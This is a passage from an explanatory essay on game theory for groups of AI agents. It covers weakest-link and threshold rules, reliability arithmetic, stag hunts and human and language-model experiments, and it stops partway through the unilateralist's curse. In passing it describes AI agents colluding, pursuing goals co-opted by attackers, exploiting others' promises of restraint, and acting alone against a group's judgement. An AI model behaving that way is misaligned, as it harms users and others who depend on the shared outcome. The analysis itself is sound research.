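# Coordination among many AI systems when one system's deviation can harm the joint outcome

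## How one system's behaviour enters the joint outcome

When several AI systems act in the same setting, such as self-driving cars on a road, trading programs in a market, or software agents on shared servers, the result depends on all of them. Sometimes a single system that behaves badly spoils the result for the whole group. Other groups still work after losing a few members, and some need only one member that does its job. This depends partly on how the systems' actions combine and partly on what each system stands to gain from its own choice. Game theory deals with both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as the study of how the choices of rational players interact to produce outcomes that perhaps none of the players intended.

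### Ten agents on one platform

Suppose ten AI agents maintain a cloud platform. Each looks after one part and should run a security check before installing an update, which uses computing time. The agents are the *players*, and each has two *actions*, running the check or skipping it. A player's *payoff* is a number that ranks the possible results for that player. Here it is the value of a working platform minus the value of any computing time spent on the check. All ten choose at once, without seeing the others' choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls this a static game, as opposed to a dynamic game, in which the players move in a set order.

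A *deviation* is a departure from the behaviour that the good result relies on, such as an agent skipping its check. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing its own choice. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* splits this into two conditions: each player's action is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. An equilibrium need not be good. If all ten agents skip their checks, and a lone check would achieve nothing, no agent gains by starting to check, so universal deviation is an equilibrium.

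The ten agents might be ten copies of one model, ten different models, or agents that answer to ten different owners. Developers can easily copy a trained model and so, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out, spread the cost of training over millions of running instances. The paper uses the word *principal* for whoever an agent acts on behalf of. A single principal may well deploy all ten agents because parts of the work must happen at the same time, the whole is too complex for one agent, or it wants some to carry on if others fail.

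How many separate systems there are depends on whether the question is about incentives, where distinct goals should be counted, or reliability, where the count should be of parts that can fail separately. If one company runs ten agents and gives them all the same goal, something can go wrong in ten places, but there is only one set of interests. Ten companies that each run a copy of the same model have ten sets of interests, though a flaw in the model may be in every copy.

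### The joint outcome rule

The *joint outcome rule* is the function that turns all the individual actions into the result the players share. One example is the rule that determines how much of a public good is provided. A public good, such as a sea wall, benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Economists had usually taken the amount to be the sum of what individuals provide. In a 1983 paper, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the sum with a "weakest-link" rule, under which the smallest contribution determines the amount, and a "best-shot" rule, under which the largest one does.

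Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height, attackers come over at the lowest point. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the best builder determines the result. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases. The fourth and last rule is a threshold, where the good result needs a set total or a set number of contributors.

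| Rule | Shared result | On the ten-agent platform |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest link) | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | One unchecked update lets an intruder into every part |
| Threshold | good if at least k of n contribute | The platform runs as long as eight parts work |
| Maximum (best shot) | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Any one agent that spots an intrusion can stop it |
| Sum | x₁ + … + xₙ | Every check removes a few more faults |

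The sum, minimum and maximum rules can all be written as one weighted sum. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each rank a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is one, X is the plain sum. If w₁ = 1 and all other weights are zero, X is the minimum. Hirshleifer used the formula for cases between these two, where low contributions count for more than high ones but don't determine the outcome alone. The formula also gives the maximum if all the weight is on the top rank, though Hirshleifer did not extend it that far in the correction.

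Participants can sometimes change the rule. Hirshleifer's main illustration was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke and the sea floods everyone if it gets over the lowest one. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that nothing stops an islander from building a dyke around the whole of his own land. On a square island split between two owners, he must then wall three side-lengths instead of two, which costs half as much again, but his neighbour's low dyke can no longer flood him. Similarly, one unchecked update endangers all ten parts of the platform only if an intruder can get from one part to the next, so an owner can change the rule by paying to isolate its part.

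### Counting good systems and counting deviations

Often each system either behaves well or does not, and the joint outcome depends only on how many of the n systems behave well. Engineers use the term *k-out-of-n system* for an arrangement that works whenever at least k of its n parts work. *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016) explains that this includes both the series system, which needs all n parts, and the parallel system, which needs only one. These two correspond to Hirshleifer's two extreme rules, because a series system lasts as long as its shortest-lived part and a parallel system lasts as long as its longest-lived part, a standard result that *Cumulative Information Generating Function and Generalized Gini Functions* (2023) restates.

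If safety needs at least k of n systems to behave well, harm needs at least n − k + 1 deviations, because n − k deviations still leave k good systems. With ten agents, a platform that needs all ten to behave well fails after one deviation, a platform that needs eight fails after three, and a platform that needs one fails only when all ten deviate. So "every system must behave well" and "one deviation is enough to cause harm" are, as far as counting goes, the same condition. They can still differ in what the deviating system has to do, which may be to leave out a check or to take a step that the other nine all decided against.

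Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA note, gives the formula for the chance that at least k of n parts work, when each works with probability p:

P(at least k) = Σ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

With ten agents and p = 0.99 it gives these values:

| Systems that must behave well | Deviations that cause harm | Probability of the good outcome | Chance of failure |
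|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 1 | 0.904 | about 1 in 10 |
| at least nine | 2 | 0.996 | about 1 in 230 |
| at least eight | 3 | 0.9999 | about 1 in 8,800 |
| at least one | 10 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

If each system behaves well with probability 0.99, a group of ten that needs all of them fails about one time in ten. With a hundred systems, the chance that all behave well drops to 0.37. Raising a group of ten to 0.99 when it needs every member would require each member to reach 0.999. *Slack*, meaning contributions beyond what the good outcome needs, has a much larger effect. If a group of ten can spare two systems, its chance of failure falls by a factor of about 840. All of these figures assume that the systems fail independently, which they rarely do, so the last row is not a forecast.

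### Whether each system has reason to behave well

The 0.99 in the table is an assumption. The table shows how many systems must behave well, but not whether each has a reason to. People can easily confuse these two questions, for instance by adding spare systems and assuming that the existing ones will behave as before.

Varian's model keeps them apart. Two agents choose efforts x₁ and x₂, and agent i receives

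P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Here F is the joint outcome rule, and P converts the output of F into the probability that the system works. Agent i values a working system at vᵢ and bears a cost of cᵢ per unit of effort. Redesigning the platform can change F without changing vᵢ and cᵢ, and a fine or a subsidy can do the reverse.

Under the sum rule, agent 1 adds effort until the value of another unit no longer exceeds its cost, which happens when v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁. Agent 2 does the same with its own v₂ and c₂. Because P flattens out as effort grows, the agent with the higher ratio of value to cost wants the higher total. If that is agent 2, then once it has supplied the total it wants, the total already exceeds what agent 1 wants, so agent 1 contributes nothing. Agent 1 is then a *free rider* because it benefits from the reliability that agent 2's effort provides. Varian shows that with n identical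 agents, total effort in equilibrium stays the same as n grows, while the total that would be best for the group rises because more agents benefit from each unit.

The joint outcome rule also affects each system's incentive, because it determines how often a system is *pivotal*, meaning that its own choice changes the result given what the others do. If all ten systems must behave well and nine already do, the tenth decides the outcome, whereas if one is enough, a system's effort matters only when the other nine have all failed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, accordingly expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments confirmed this. The bottom row of the table above is therefore by far the safest if the 0.99 holds, but it is also where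 each system has the weakest incentive to maintain that figure.

### Four causes of deviation

*Temptation* is the best-understood cause of deviation in game theory, and its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may achieve less of them than if they had not acted rationally. It names four payoffs: the reward R for joint cooperation, the punishment P for joint defection, the temptation T for defecting alone and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone. The dilemma arises when T > R > P > S.

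Two of the platform's agents can be in this position, or in one that looks much like it. Suppose first that each check costs the agent that runs it 3 and is worth 2 to both agents, whatever the other does. Then suppose instead that a check costs 1, and that both agents receive 2 if both check and nothing otherwise. The second set of payoffs comes from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, which Brooks reproduces. One agent's payoffs are then:

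| What the two agents do | Benefits add up | Both checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both check (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Only this agent checks (S) | −1 | −1 |
| Only this agent skips (T) | 2 | 0 |
| Both skip (P) | 0 | 0 |

The two cases differ in a single number. Where benefits add up, skipping is always better: it yields 2 instead of 1 if the other agent checks, and 0 instead of −1 if it does not. Where both checks are needed, an agent that expects the other to check does best to check as well. It may still skip out of *fear* that the other won't check, which would leave it with −1 for checking alone. Game theorists call this doubt about the other's choice strategic uncertainty.

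Fear and temptation therefore need different remedies. A convincing assurance that the other agent will check removes the fear that it won't, but not the temptation to skip. A tempted agent that believes the assurance can even expect to collect the full 2 by skipping. In the dilemma, a penalty for skipping works if it exceeds 1.

Copies of one model may be a special case. The argument for skipping treats the other agent's choice as fixed, and some decision theorists doubt that an agent should reason this way against a near-duplicate. According to Hammond and colleagues, these theorists argue that an agent facing a sufficiently similar opponent should expect it to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. This reasoning is contested, and it does not apply when the other agent runs on a quite different model.

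*Error* involves no motive. An agent may run the check and misread the output, and no penalty or assurance will make it read more accurately. Errors can also arise between systems that each work well alone. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes "accidental steering", in which several agents change a shared system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. The agent that fails could not have triggered the failure by itself. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure deliberately does not require malice.

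Last, a system may have a *different goal*. Its payoffs then differ from those its designers specified, perhaps because training went wrong or because an attacker took it over (Manheim lists this as goal co-option). The outcome everyone else considers good may have no value or negative value to it, and a penalty that would deter an ordinary free rider may have no effect.

All four causes can look identical from outside, since each leads to a missed check, but they affect the ten-system calculation very differently. Occasional, unrelated errors fit it well because they resemble a one-in-a-hundred chance for each system. Temptation does not fit, because if one agent has good reason to skip the check, every agent with the same payoffs has the same reason, and p may fall from 0.99 to near zero for all ten at once.

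### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues apply this term broadly, to any outcome that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. *Collusion* is undesirable cooperation, such as pricing programs keeping prices high at customers' expense.

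Their own experiment on miscoordination used two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old. They trained one copy further on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without the extra training and in 31 of 40 with it. Better models might not have done better unless they could talk to each other, because each copy had correctly learned a rule that conflicted with the other's. It is also hard to say which copy deviated, because the two had no agreed behaviour to deviate from.

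As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on it in 2024, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they think greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

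Miscoordination and conflict are both clearly relevant to deviation. Temptation falls under conflict, and a different goal usually does too. Fear can produce either miscoordination or conflict, depending on how far the agents' interests overlap. Plain error fits less neatly, and Hammond and colleagues treat failures from incompetence separately from the three categories. Collusion matters in a narrower set of cases, where safety depends on some systems refusing to go along with others. For example, a platform that needs eight good agents out of ten can tolerate two that deviate separately, but has no protection against three that act together.

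## When every system must do its part

When two agents' checks are useful only if both agents run them, the agents face what game theorists call a *stag hunt*, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, which is a smaller meal, but the hunter who stays behind then gets little or nothing.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, had language models play a stag hunt with these payoffs:

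| One hunter's payoff | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 10 | 1 |
| Hunts hare | 8 | 5 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 10 to 8. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 5 to 1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. Hunting stag together is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that it is at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium. A hunter has a reason to leave the stag hunt only if they doubt that their partner will stay.

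It doesn't take much doubt to make hare the better choice. Suppose a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability q. Hunting stag then yields 10q + 1(1 − q) on average, and hunting hare yields 8q + 5(1 − q), so stag is better only if q is above two thirds. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do and sets q at one half expects 5.5 from stag and 6.5 from hare. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action is what John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called *risk-dominant*. Here that is the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. If a hare were worth 3 whatever the other hunter did, the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

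*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios about AI risks, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and a race for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. Assuring a laboratory that its rivals will cooperate may therefore be enough to get it to adopt a safe practice, but not to keep it from racing.

### The weakest-link game

The stag hunt has a natural extension to many players and many levels of effort. In a *weakest-link game*, also called a minimum-effort game, each of n players chooses an effort e, and player i receives

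a · min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b · eᵢ, with a > b > 0.

Each unit of the lowest effort adds a to every player's payoff, while each unit of a player's own effort subtracts b from that player's payoff. On the ten-agent platform, effort e could be how thoroughly an agent checks its updates, from 0 to 10, if an intruder always gets in through the least-checked part. With a = 2 and b = 1, ten agents that all choose 6 each receive 12 − 6 = 6.

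An agent that moves away from a common effort level on its own always loses. If it adds a unit of effort, it loses b, because the other nine agents keep the lowest effort where it was. If it removes a unit, it gains b but loses a, because the lowest effort falls by one. Since a is larger than b, it ends up worse off by a − b. This is true at any common level, so every common effort level, including zero, is a Nash equilibrium. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because any agent above the lowest effort would do better by dropping to it. With levels from 0 to 10, the game has eleven equilibria, not counting those in which players randomise.

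All ten agents rank the eleven common levels in the same order. At a common level e, each receives (a − b)e, so the highest level is payoff-dominant. Zero is safer, because an agent that chooses it receives at least zero whatever the others do, whereas an agent that chooses 10 receives −10 if a single other agent chooses zero. Strategic uncertainty can therefore still lead the group to the lowest level, even though all the agents know the rules and want the same outcome.

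### How sure each player must be

The amount of confidence that high effort requires is easy to work out when there are only two levels, a low one L and a high one H. Suppose an agent expects each of the n − 1 others to choose H with probability q, independently of one another. The chance that all of them do so is q^(n−1). If the agent itself chooses H, the lowest effort is H in that case and L otherwise, so its expected payoff is

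a · [L + (H − L) · q^(n−1)] − b · H.

If it chooses L, the lowest effort is L for certain and it receives (a − b) · L. The difference between the two is

(H − L) · [a · q^(n−1) − b],

which is positive only if q^(n−1) > b/a. The distance between the two levels drops out. What remains is the cost of effort as a share of its value, b/a, and the number of players. Solving for q gives the confidence that an agent needs in each of the others:

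| b/a | 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.774 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.999 |

In the middle row, effort uses up half the value it produces when everyone joins in. An agent in a pair should then choose high effort if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same. In a group of ten, an agent that is 90% sure of each of the others should choose low. Reducing the share used up by effort helps a pair a great deal but a large group far less. Even when that share is a tenth, an agent in a group of a hundred should choose low if it has a 3% doubt about each of the others.

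This also changes how to interpret reliability figures for groups that need every member. If each of ten agents behaves well with probability 0.99, the probability that an agent's nine partners all behave well is 0.99⁹, or 0.91. That is above one half, so effort is worthwhile. In a group of a hundred, the probability falls to 0.99⁹⁹, or 0.37, and the agent does better to stop trying. Low effort becomes the better choice at 70 agents. In groups this large, each agent would have slipped only one time in a hundred, but the chance that someone else will slip makes deliberate low effort the sensible choice for all of them. A reliability calculation that holds each member at 0.99 leaves out this deliberate low effort, which has a much larger effect than the accidental slips.

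The exponent n − 1 comes from assuming that the others choose independently. If they always act alike, all choosing H or all choosing L, the chance that all choose H is q, and the requirement stays at b/a however large the group is. Copies of one model may come close to acting alike, which matters a lot for interpreting tests in which a model plays against itself.

### A single prediction from small private errors

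A game with eleven equilibria does not predict which one players will reach. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's 1993 article *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* proposed a way to get a prediction. In the usual model, every player knows the payoffs exactly, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Carlsson and van Damme instead supposed that each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Even a tiny error, which hardly affects a player's beliefs about the payoffs, greatly changes what the player can conclude about the others.

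For example, suppose two agents each gain 2 if both run a check and nothing if only one does. Running a check lowers an agent's payoff by some amount t, and each agent has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of t. In principle, t could be any number, including one above 2 or below zero.

An agent that estimates the cost of a check at more than 2 skips it whatever the other does. If an agent's estimate is just below 2, the other's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other skips with a probability of roughly one half or more. A check is then worth at most 2 × ½ = 1, less than its estimated cost of nearly 2, so this agent skips as well. Both agents can follow this reasoning, so an agent with a slightly lower estimate can infer that anyone with a higher one will skip, and it skips too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until the estimated cost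 reaches 1.

Starting from low cost estimates, an agent whose estimate is below zero always checks. An agent just above zero faces at least an even chance that the other checks, so its own check is worth at least 1 and costs almost nothing. Repeating this reasoning extends it to higher estimates, and it also stops at 1. The only behaviour that survives is for each agent to check if its estimate is below 1 and skip if it is above. As the errors shrink, this leads to the equilibrium in which both check whenever a check costs less than half its value. That equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, and Carlsson and van Damme proved that the surviving equilibrium is also risk-dominant in other two-player, two-action games under fairly mild conditions.

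By the same reasoning, high effort is harder to sustain in larger groups that need everyone. An agent exactly at the dividing line has no idea where its estimate ranks among the n, so each rank is equally likely. All the others will check only if its estimate is the highest, which has probability 1/n. High effort can therefore be sustained only if b/a is below 1/n, which is one half for a pair, one tenth for ten agents and one hundredth for a hundred. This result fits the earlier condition because 1/n is the average of q^(n−1) when every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

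Real players may not reason through such a long chain. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory in a 2004 experiment on a related game, in which a risky action paid off if enough players took it. Players used cut-offs of the predicted kind but were somewhat more willing to take the risk than the theory implies.

### What people do

The economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published the standard laboratory test of the weakest-link game in 1990, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. After each of the ten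 rounds, the experimenters announced only the lowest number.

In the first round 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, but no group's lowest number was above 4. From the fourth round on, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing it, though most had started far higher. If each of 14 others has a 31% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all of them do is less than one in ten million. A student who chose 7 in the first round and then heard the group's lowest number had good reason to choose a lower number next.

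The cost ratio in this experiment is one half, so a two-level version with 15 players would require a confidence of 0.95 in each of the others. Two variations suggest that the collapse came from caution rather than a misunderstanding of the rules. When Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, so that choosing a high number could no longer hurt the person who chose it, the large majority chose 7. When they brought the cost back, most returned to 1. They also had students play in pairs with the original payoffs, and most pairs that stayed together reached 7 and remained there. Group size is not the only difference, since a player with one fixed partner can hold out at 7 for a round or two and wait for the partner to follow. Doing so loses little money in a pair but has almost no chance of working among fifteen strangers.

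The cost of effort also matters in pairs. In *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*, Goeree and Holt had randomly matched pairs choose efforts between 110 and 170. Efforts moved towards the top of the range when a unit of effort cost a quarter of its value and towards the bottom when it cost three quarters. The Nash equilibria are the same in both cases, so they don't predict this difference, but risk dominance correctly predicts its direction.

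### Talking first and growing slowly

If low effort comes from doubt about what others will do, reducing that doubt should help. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Each player in a pair chose between a safe action that always earned 800 points and a risky one that earned 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky action had the higher expected score only if a player was more than 80% sure the other would choose it too. Without communication, 97% of pairs in the later rounds both chose the safe action, and none both chose the risky one. When one player could first make a nonbinding announcement of their choice, 53% of pairs both chose the risky action. When both players could make an announcement, 91% did.

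Such announcements are not obviously credible. Robert Aumann pointed out that in some stag hunts a player wants the other to hunt stag regardless of what the player itself intends. With the payoffs Zhou and colleagues use, a hunter who goes for the hare earns 8 if the other hunts stag and 5 if not, so it would promise to hunt stag even if it planned to hunt hare. In the weakest-link game, an agent that plans to contribute little has no motive to mislead the others, because its own low effort already fixes the result and it gains nothing if they contribute more. Announcements are therefore more credible where a single shortfall does the most damage. However, an agent that wants the group to fail still has a reason to lie, and an honest announcement is not much use if the agent that made it later makes a mistake.

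Communication has also worked in larger groups. Blume and Ortmann (2007) had nine players each send a number, at no cost, before choosing one. The payoffs were close to those of the 1990 experiment, and the messages raised the group's efforts considerably. Brandts and Cooper assigned managers to groups of four that had already fallen to low effort. The manager could raise the bonus for a higher minimum or talk to the workers, and talking worked better. The most effective messages were plain requests for a specific high effort and a reminder of what everyone would gain.

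In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber tested whether large groups coordinate better if they grow gradually. He began with pairs, which usually reach high effort, and added players one at a time until the group had twelve. Newcomers watched the earlier rounds before joining. Groups that started with twelve members sank to low effort, as the 1990 groups had. Some of the groups that grew kept their efforts well above the minimum at full size, though others fell to lower effort as they grew. Growth did not help when newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds. In the condition q^(n−1) > b/a, the record of past rounds raises q before each new player raises n.

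In their 2007 survey, *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann argued that coordination failure is less typical than the early experiments suggested, because fairly modest changes in payoffs, feedback or communication often prevent it. The classic finding perhaps shows what happens when a large group of strangers choose simultaneously, cannot talk and learn only the worst result. AI agents on a shared platform need not face those conditions. Their operators can let them exchange plans, add them gradually or have them move in sequence, which removes part of the uncertainty.

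### What language models do

Three recent studies had language models play games of this kind. In all three, the models coordinated on the good outcome fairly often, but it is less clear why.

Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from 2024. Copies of each model played several coordination games against one another, including the stag hunt and a minimum-effort game. The researchers scored efficiency in each game by placing the players' payoff on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 1 (the highest), and compared the scores with published human results. In the minimum-effort game, the models consistently chose numbers that gave high efficiency and scored much higher than people. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the models' choices vary less. That is plausible, since the outcome of this game depends on the lowest choice, and less variation alone raises the minimum. However,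 the paper doesn't report the payoffs or group size for this game, so one cannot tell how demanding the test was. Choosing a high number takes far more confidence in the other players in a group of fifteen where effort greatly reduces the payoff than in a pair where it reduces the payoff only slightly.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran a ten-player weakest-link game with 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model formed two groups of five. Each copy chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus its own effort. The researchers ran 50 five-round games per model. Of the six games tested, this was by far the easiest for the models. In this game, 64%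 of results came within 20% of the best outcome, compared with 0.5% in a game about sharing a common pool of resources.

Kumar and colleagues list zero effort as the Nash prediction in their table of games and measure how far each model is from it. But they say elsewhere in the paper that every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. A group that settles at 5 is as much in equilibrium as one at 0 or 10, so its score shouldn't be read as halfway between cooperation and self-interest. They also call zero risk-dominant, which stretches the term beyond two players, though the idea behind it is reasonable. With two players and these payoffs, the confidence a player needs that the other will choose high would be exactly one half, so neither extreme would be risk-dominant. But with ten players, an agent that expects each of the others to choose by coin toss has only a 1 in 512 chance that all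 nine choose high.

The smallest models did best in the weakest-link game. Three of them, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, averaged efforts of 9.9 to 10, while larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 averaged between 6.1 and 9.5. The same three took 9.5 to 10 units out of 10 from the common pool, the most selfish choice in that game. In a third game, where contributing little more than one unit per round would have been enough, they gave about nine. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models default to extreme choices and fail to tell the games apart. An agent that always picks the largest number looks like an ideal partner in the weakest-link game, so the high efforts there don't show that small models trust one another more.

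The wording of the task may have helped as well. The standard instructions told every player that everyone would do best if all chose 10, provided they could trust that nobody would go lower. Van Huyck's students had to work that out from a payoff table. An alternative wording without the explicit recommendation of 10 made no clear difference, but Kumar and colleagues report this only for all six games combined.

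Average effort is also a weak measure in a game where only the minimum counts. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 5, the average is 9.5, near the top of the range for the larger models. The nine then receive 2 × 5 − 10 = 0 each, the same as if everyone had done nothing, and the tenth receives 5. If all ten had chosen 10, each would have received 10, so a 5% drop in average effort reduces the group's total payoff by 95%. Kumar and colleagues cite a mean human effort of about 3 to 4 from earlier studies, but the 1990 experiment used a scale from 1 to 7 and larger groups, so this comparison too is only a rough guide.

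The O-ring game, another of the six, has a gentler version of the same rule. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Workers in two teams each draw between 0 and 10 units from a shared pool, and a team's output depends on the product of its members' draws. Both teams must reach a fixed output, or no one gets the reward of 20. As with a minimum, one worker who draws nothing reduces the team's output to zero. But a product lets one member make up for another's small shortfall, which a minimum never does. If all ten workers draw 6, both teams just succeed, and if one then drops to 5, that worker's team fails unless a teammate goes up to 7. Everyone drawing 6 is again an equilibrium, because any worker who drew less would lose the reward. Everyone drawing zero is also an equilibrium.

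Kumar and colleagues also tested whether behaviour in the games predicts performance on real work by having the same models write scientific reports in teams with a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game produced slightly more accurate reports, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation of effort, but their reports were also of lower quality and less complete. The association with completeness was no longer clear in a stricter analysis. High effort in the game is therefore at best weak evidence that a model will be a good team member.

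The third study comes closest to the decisions that matter for safety. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks, each built on one of six two-player games. They kept 1,535 scenarios, including 317 stag hunts. A model reads a story of about 300 words from one side's point of view, with no payoff table, and recommends an action. It then does the same separately for the other side. The two recommendations count as a success if together they give the highest total payoff.

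Over 15 models, mostly from 2025, the stag-hunt score averages 0.57. The spread is wide:

| Model | Stag-hunt score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 |

General capability does not explain the ranking, since a model with 8 billion parameters shares first place and GPT-5.2 scores well below its predecessor. A low score need not reflect poor reasoning, because the stag hunt score, unlike a prisoner's dilemma score, measures willingness to rely on a stranger. The safe action in a stag hunt is also an equilibrium, and a model may be giving defensible advice when it recommends that action to a minister or security chief who cannot be sure what the other side will do.

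Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies by adding a few sentences to the stories. Across all six games and six models, an independent mediator who privately recommended the good action raised the success rate by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%. Some of this effect may be plain obedience, since the mediator's sentence names the right action. Contracts binding the other side raised the rate by only 3 points. In Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way, telling a model that the other side would give way often led it to press ahead. Collisions rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. The finding that talk helps people coordinate thus seems to carry over to models only in games where players have no motive to exploit what the other side says, which fits Aumann's objection.

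### What a model's games against itself can show

All three studies rely mainly on *self-play*, in which copies of one model fill every position. This is a fair test of one realistic arrangement, in which a single company runs many copies of the same model. It shows whether the copies make the same choice without talking, and whether that choice is good.

It shows much less about strategic uncertainty. A copy that always chooses 10 will meet others that always choose 10, and will score perfectly without forming any view of them. A copy that reasons "the others will do whatever I do" is in effect choosing between everyone going high and everyone going low, and should choose high in a group of any size. Neither copy needs more confidence as the number of players grows, and Kumar and colleagues found no clear effect of group size in games of 6 to 20 players. Their estimate pools all six games,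 so it is weak evidence about this one, but it is what one would expect if the models did not treat the others as independent and uncertain, whereas people in the same position plainly did.

Self-play also doesn't show what happens when one member differs. Cobben and colleagues found that mixed pairs scored 6 points lower on average across all their games, and that the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. That loss is modest, but these games had only two players. They suggest that a two-player game can be read as a slice of a larger one with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, and they expect their findings to carry over to many players. This is doubtful for stag hunts that need everyone, because the slice is informative only if all the others are already doing their part, which is the main thing in question.

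If pairs of agents succeed in a stag hunt 57% of the time and the two choose independently, each chooses stag with a probability of about 0.75. Ten such agents would all choose it only about 6% of the time. If copies of a model instead all make the same choice in a given scenario, ten copies would succeed as often as two, 57% of the time. Copies are probably closer to this second case, because Cobben and colleagues found that a model gave its usual answer in 92% of repeated runs. Ten models from different developers might not agree this consistently, and the hunt fails if even one of them treats the scenario as too risky.

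## When one system's action is enough to cause harm

When a good outcome requires every system to hold back, one system can spoil it by acting, for instance by publishing dangerous information or installing a faulty update on a shared platform. In a stag hunt, a hunter spoils the outcome by leaving, and the only reason to leave is doubt about the others. A system that is supposed to hold back may also act because it misjudges the action, because other systems' carelessness has made its own caution less useful, or because its action has different effects when another system acts too.

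### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen conclude that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and temperatures fall for everyone. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the nation with the most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and the most favourable of twenty estimates is likely to be too favourable. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. The rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

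In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Let q be the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one. All n agents refrain with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

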